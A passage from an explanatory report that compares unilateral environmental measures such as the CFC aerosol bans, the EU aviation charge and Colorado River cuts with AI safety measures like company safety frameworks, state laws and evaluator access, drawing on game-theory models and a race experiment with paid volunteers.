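| Ozone layer | United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway | Low, because other propellants worked | Most of Europe did not copy the aerosol bans, but every country later joined the treaty | Montreal Protocol in 1987, later tightened to a phase-out |
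| Aircraft and ships | European Union | Threats of retaliation over flights, extra costs for shipping companies | The UN aviation agency, with a much cheaper scheme | Weak for aviation, unfinished for shipping |
| Colorado River | Arizona, California and Nevada | High, at 1.25 million acre-feet a year | Mexico, but not the four upstream states | No seven-state agreement, so the federal government imposed a plan |
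| Safety frameworks | Anthropic | Low for publishing a framework, potentially very high for pausing | At least 11 other companies published frameworks | Voluntary commitments in Seoul, then disclosure laws |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Compliance costs and American objections | South Korea, in part | One technical standard cited, high-risk duties postponed |
| US state laws | California | Low for developers that already had frameworks | New York and Illinois | Federal bill still under negotiation |
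| Evaluators and pauses | Anthropic on evaluators, OpenAI on pauses | Low for evaluators, higher for pauses | OpenAI let evaluators in with less access, and no rival clearly paused in response | Standards body in preparation, voluntary White House Accord |
| Declarations | Britain in 2023, France in 2026 | Very low | Many governments for vague texts, six in all for the Paris Call | No binding standard |

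### Six conditions

A measure should spread more easily if it requires little sacrifice or brings benefits that make up for it. Safety frameworks fit this well, because a company could publish one without changing much else. Whether a measure spreads depends on what the next actor stands to lose, which can shrink over time. Americans lost little when CFC aerosols were banned, but the European Community declined to follow for years. Britain exported CFCs and had more to lose. Chatterji, Ghosal and colleagues (2009) argue in *Unilateral Measures and Emissions Mitigation* that one country's emission cuts can have positive spillovers both at home and abroad. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, goes further and doubts that free riding is the right diagnosis of climate politics.

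Control over market access helped bring South Korea into the Montreal Protocol, because its electronics companies needed American and European customers. The EU had just as firm control over access to its airports, but it backed down under pressure from China and the United States. Restricting market access works poorly against a country that can close a large market of its own in response.

A measure does more good when little of the activity it restricts moves elsewhere, but this low leakage gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. On the Colorado River, hardly anything could leak to the upstream states, because they cannot draw on water that Arizona leaves in Lake Mead, yet they refused to match the cuts. Leakage was a serious worry for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who restricted trade partly to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and membership then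 grew.

Safety frameworks seem to fit the idea that a measure spreads when others can check compliance. Anyone can verify that a company has published a framework, and publishing spread further than any real readiness to pause. But a company also gives up far less by publishing than by pausing, so we cannot tell from this case which explanation is right. The summit declarations do not fit the idea, since more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text even though it contained almost nothing to check. Signatures can spread without verification because they commit the signers to so little.

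Mexico promised to save water, but only once the American states had adopted a specific plan of their own, and both sides then saved. The EU also made a conditional offer when it suspended its charge on long-haul flights, but it asked the UN aviation agency to act without fixing how strict the result must be. The agency adopted CORSIA, a scheme with a small fraction of the cost of the European charge.

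Arizona and its Lower Basin neighbours moved towards an agreement partly because the federal government might otherwise have imposed worse terms, but the four states upstream had little to fear from federal rules. Countries negotiating with each other rarely face a higher authority that can impose terms on them. AI companies do, but the American government has so far preferred a voluntary accord.

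Three of these measures failed to spread because the parties that needed persuading were no worse off for staying out. The low cost of the aerosol ban, the lack of leakage on the Colorado and the federal threat to Arizona all mattered to the first movers instead.

Eight chosen cases cannot show how often unilateral measures spread. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. All eight have a visible first mover and a joint standard under discussion, so they leave out measures that nobody noticed or that quietly ended. The five AI cases also overlap heavily, because Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all of them, and none is over yet.

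### Hoel's case against going first

The best-known formal argument against acting alone is in Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991). In his model, countries emit the same pollutant. Each benefits from every country's cuts but pays only for its own. Every further tonne cut brings less benefit and costs more than the one before. A selfish country therefore stops when cutting another tonne would cost it more than it would gain.

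If one country begins to value emissions cuts for reasons beyond its own costs and benefits, it cuts more. Each further tonne cut is then worth less to the other countries, so they cut a little less. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give an example with five countries. The first raises its cut from 30 units to 40, the other four each reduce theirs from 47 to 46, and the total cut rises from 218 to 224. The other countries' response cancels four of the ten extra units, but total emissions still fall.

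The outlook is worse if the countries negotiate afterwards. In a simplified example, two countries can each cut emissions by up to 10 tonnes. Each tonne costs the country that cuts it 1.5 and benefits both countries by 1 each, so neither cuts anything alone. If a treaty makes both cut 10 tonnes, each gains 20 and pays 15, which leaves it 5 better off.

Now suppose the first country promises to cut 6 tonnes whatever happens. The second gets a benefit of 6 without signing anything, so it will not agree to cut 10 tonnes for a net benefit of 5. Even if the first country cuts the full 10, the second will sign only if its own share is below 8. Total cuts then stay under 18 tonnes, when they could have reached 20, so the early promise has raised total emissions.

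Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government into cutting alone, as Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, quotes him. But the result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The first country keeps its cut even if the talks fail, and the others know this.
- What each country gets from the talks depends on how well it would do without a deal.
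- The other countries respond only to their own costs and benefits. Hoel expressly left aside whether a good example might change their behaviour.
- Everyone already knows what cutting costs, so an early cut teaches nobody anything.

Brandt changes the last assumption by modelling countries with similar costs, one of which privately discovers that these costs are low. Announcing this would not convince the others, but a large cut would, and they may then cut more too. He also warns that the country that goes first tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it is likely to be disappointed. In *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013), the first mover instead reveals that pollution does more damage than others believed.

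The aerosol ban offers a rough historical check. Soon after it took effect, Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter warned that the United States had given the rest of the world a free ride and "may have seriously eroded its bargaining leverage". Europe's later resistance fits that warning. By 1986, however, American producers expected more rules at home and wanted a treaty to bind their foreign competitors. Hoel's model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out companies that lobby for equal treatment abroad.

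#### Does a good example help?

Sturm and Weimann tested whether one player's example influences others, using 120 economics students in Magdeburg who played in 24 groups of five for ten rounds. In half the groups, one player moved first and the other four saw that choice before making their own. A purely self-interested first player would have cut about 18 or 25 units, depending on the version of the game. The best outcome for the group required about 80.

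In the early rounds, most leaders made choices close to what was best for the group. A few followers reciprocated, but most took advantage, so leaders lost a lot by setting an example and usually failed to get others to follow it.

The students could not talk, make conditional offers or sign an agreement, and the researchers had taught them beforehand which choices would serve them best. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a company that publishes its reasons, hires evaluators and lobbies for a law. It does suggest that a company relying on example alone should not expect much from its rivals.

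### Heal and Kunreuther's tipping coalitions

In Hoel's model, countries do less when others do more. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied the opposite case, where each adopter gives the others more reason to adopt. In one of their examples, an airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, so screening is worth less to it when the others do not screen theirs.

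Suppose that losing a plane costs an airline 100, that its own unscreened bags create a 10 percent chance of losing one, and that screening them costs 9. If no dangerous bags arrive from other airlines, screening is worth 10, so the airline will pay for it. But if bags from the largest airline add a separate 15 percent chance of losing the plane, and bags from all the others add 5 percent, screening is worth only about 8.1 (10 × 0.85 × 0.95), because the plane may be lost anyway. The airline will then choose not to screen.

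If the largest airline alone starts screening, the value of screening to each of the others rises to 9.5, and they all screen too without being forced to. Heal and Kunreuther call a group that can set off this change a tipping set. It can be very small if the others depend heavily on what its members do. Heal and Kunreuther suggested that climate negotiations might have a tipping set, in which case a few countries could start without a global agreement. In the earlier example, three of the five developers formed such a set when each new adopter lowered the cost of the measure.

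Whether an AI safety measure spreads depends largely on whether it resembles baggage screening or Hoel's pollution cuts. A common format for test results or incident reports is more like baggage screening, while a slowdown in AI development is more like a pollution cut. Negotiators can sometimes make a measure of the second kind work like the first, as they did by adding trade restrictions to the Montreal Protocol.

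The theory shows that a tipping set can exist, but it doesn't identify which actors belong to one. To identify them among frontier developers, someone would need to know what each safety measure costs each company and how much that company loses when rivals skip the measure. Companies have little reason to reveal either figure truthfully.

### Voluntary promises with penalties

A promise is worth more if the actor who makes it would lose something by breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which have a cost, or skips them and works 1.5 times as fast. A developer that wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

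With the figures used in the model, the two developers together do better with unsafe work when the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, even a selfish developer tends to work safely. Between those thresholds, both would do better if they both worked safely, but the simulated developers drift towards unsafe work.

The developers can also promise each other to work safely. A promise binds only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it loses speed as a penalty. One that never promised can take risks without punishment, but cautious developers will not hold back when competing with it. The simulation has 100 players, who tend to copy strategies that earn more. At intermediate risk, the strategy that often wins is to promise, keep the promise and punish those who break it. At low risk, developers openly decline to promise and race ahead.

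For this to work well, a penalty has to slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. Otherwise, some players promise safety and then break their word. An outside institution can impose the penalties instead, with similar results. That would suit AI better, because a company has few lawful ways to slow a rival down. The EU's code of practice already works somewhat like this, except that companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the AI Act.

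Han and colleagues conclude that penalising all unsafe work would be "over-regulation" when risk is low, but their calculation counts only the two developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, unsafe work would be worth restricting at much lower levels of risk. They also assume that everyone can recognise a broken promise, but recognising one is a large part of the difficulty with real safety frameworks.

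### A race between paid volunteers

The Anh Han, who helped develop that model, also helped run an experiment with real people, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played online in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

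Players also earned small amounts in every round. If both chose safely, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafely, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But unsafe choices raised the risk of losing everything, which only winners faced. That risk was the maximum for the player's group multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely.

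The researchers recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The table covers choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of losing everything | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0 percent |
| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4 percent |

The researchers predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but people did not. At those average rates, a winner in one group would have faced roughly a 33 percent chance of losing everything, and a winner in the other group 51 percent. People's willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict how they played either.

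The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it did choose the unsafe option more often. That was sensible under the rules, because over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who were always safe.

The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers devised after their predictions had failed. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Lagging participants therefore chose the unsafe option more often in some circumstances, but the evidence for this is weak.

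The evidence for copying is somewhat stronger. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect those differences.

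At most, the experiment shows that people can end up matching each other's risks without being especially fond of risk, and that a larger danger to themselves may not stop them. It cannot show that OpenAI would cut corners if it fell behind Anthropic. The participants had a £2 prize and two minutes for each choice, while a company risking billions of dollars has lawyers, investors, regulators and a reputation, and makes its decisions over months.

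#### If the disaster hits everyone

In both the model and the experiment, only the risk-taker loses from a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers a disaster that strikes all the competitors. Suppose each of two developers would lose 1,000 in a disaster that has a 20 percent chance of happening whoever deploys first. Each expects to lose 200 either way, so only the prize affects its decision, and both race. They would still race if the disaster were ten times as large.

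This argument holds only if the rival would deploy anyway and is no more dangerous than oneself. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the premise more directly. They allow that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think one actor can influence another's choice. If they are right, restraint by one developer has some value even without an agreement. The copying observed in the experiment modestly supports their view, though the Magdeburg students mostly exploited a cautious leader.

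### Do early measures delay joint ones?

A measure taken by one actor may reduce the pressure for a broader one. In the United States, the aerosol ban may have weakened the push to restrict other uses of CFCs. A first measure can also set a weak standard that others settle for, as happened when New York gave up its stricter bill to match California's law. Once companies had adapted to one state's disclosure rules, opponents could more easily portray a stricter law elsewhere as an unnecessary complication.

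The usual reply is that first movers supply tested legislative text, as California did for Illinois, and show that a measure is feasible. Later legislators can point to Anthropic's classifiers, for example, when a company says that such a safeguard is impossible.

Both sides have good examples, but the reply's description of the text as tested is too strong, because states have copied rules before anyone knew how well they worked. A safeguard that Anthropic can afford may also be too expensive for a company a tenth of its size.

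Aviation provides a partial check on whether unilateral measures delay a joint agreement by relieving the pressure to reach one. UN talks produced no global scheme between 1997 and 2008, when the EU passed its law on flights, which suggests that unilateral measures were not the main cause of delay. Nobody can observe, though, what would have happened after 2008 without that law.

A weak joint standard is a more serious danger. The danger depends largely on whether the standard allows stricter rules, as the Montreal Protocol did, or gives opponents an argument against them, as CORSIA has. American AI law could still develop in either direction.

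### Where the resource cases mislead

AI safety has no unit of measurement like tonnes of CFCs or the water level of a reservoir. Two competent evaluators may test the same model and reach different conclusions because they asked different questions or because one tried harder to make it misbehave. A model may also behave differently once it has new tools or works alongside a thousand copies of itself. An AI treaty that required a 50 percent cut in risk would therefore be meaningless today, whereas the Montreal negotiators could agree to a 50 percent cut in CFCs.

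Rules for AI development tend to use measures such as computing power, spending and days of testing because these are easier to count. But a company can test for more days without making its model safer. Limits on CFC production are different because a tonne of CFCs that is never produced cannot damage the ozone layer.

CFC producers could also make money from substitutes, which gave them a reason to support a treaty. No substitute offers everything a frontier model does without the dangers. Companies can sell safeguards and testing services, and cautious customers may pay for a more reliable model, but a limit on capability removes part of what the developer sells.

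Harm to the ozone layer depended on total emissions, so each country that cut its use reduced the damage by a fairly predictable amount. A single AI developer, by contrast, might cause a catastrophe alone. If five developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the combined chance would be about 9.6 percent, and perfect safeguards at four of them would reduce it to 2 percent. If the fifth had a 50 percent chance, the same safeguards would reduce the total only from about 54 percent to 50 percent. How much a coalition reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on which developers stay outside it, even if no activity moves to them.

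AI also changes far faster than CFCs did. The chemicals did not change in the thirteen years between the first paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart in September 2026. By the time the EU cited its first harmonised standard for AI, many of the models on sale when the public enquiry began had successors. Standards for how a company manages its work may survive such changes, but a detailed test for one kind of model may be out of date before anyone has to use it.

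A cheap AI safeguard could also spread much faster than substitutes for CFCs did, if the company that invents it is willing to share it. Replacing the world's refrigerators took years, whereas a developer can add a new filter to a model on its own servers in a day, and rivals can copy the idea as soon as it is published.
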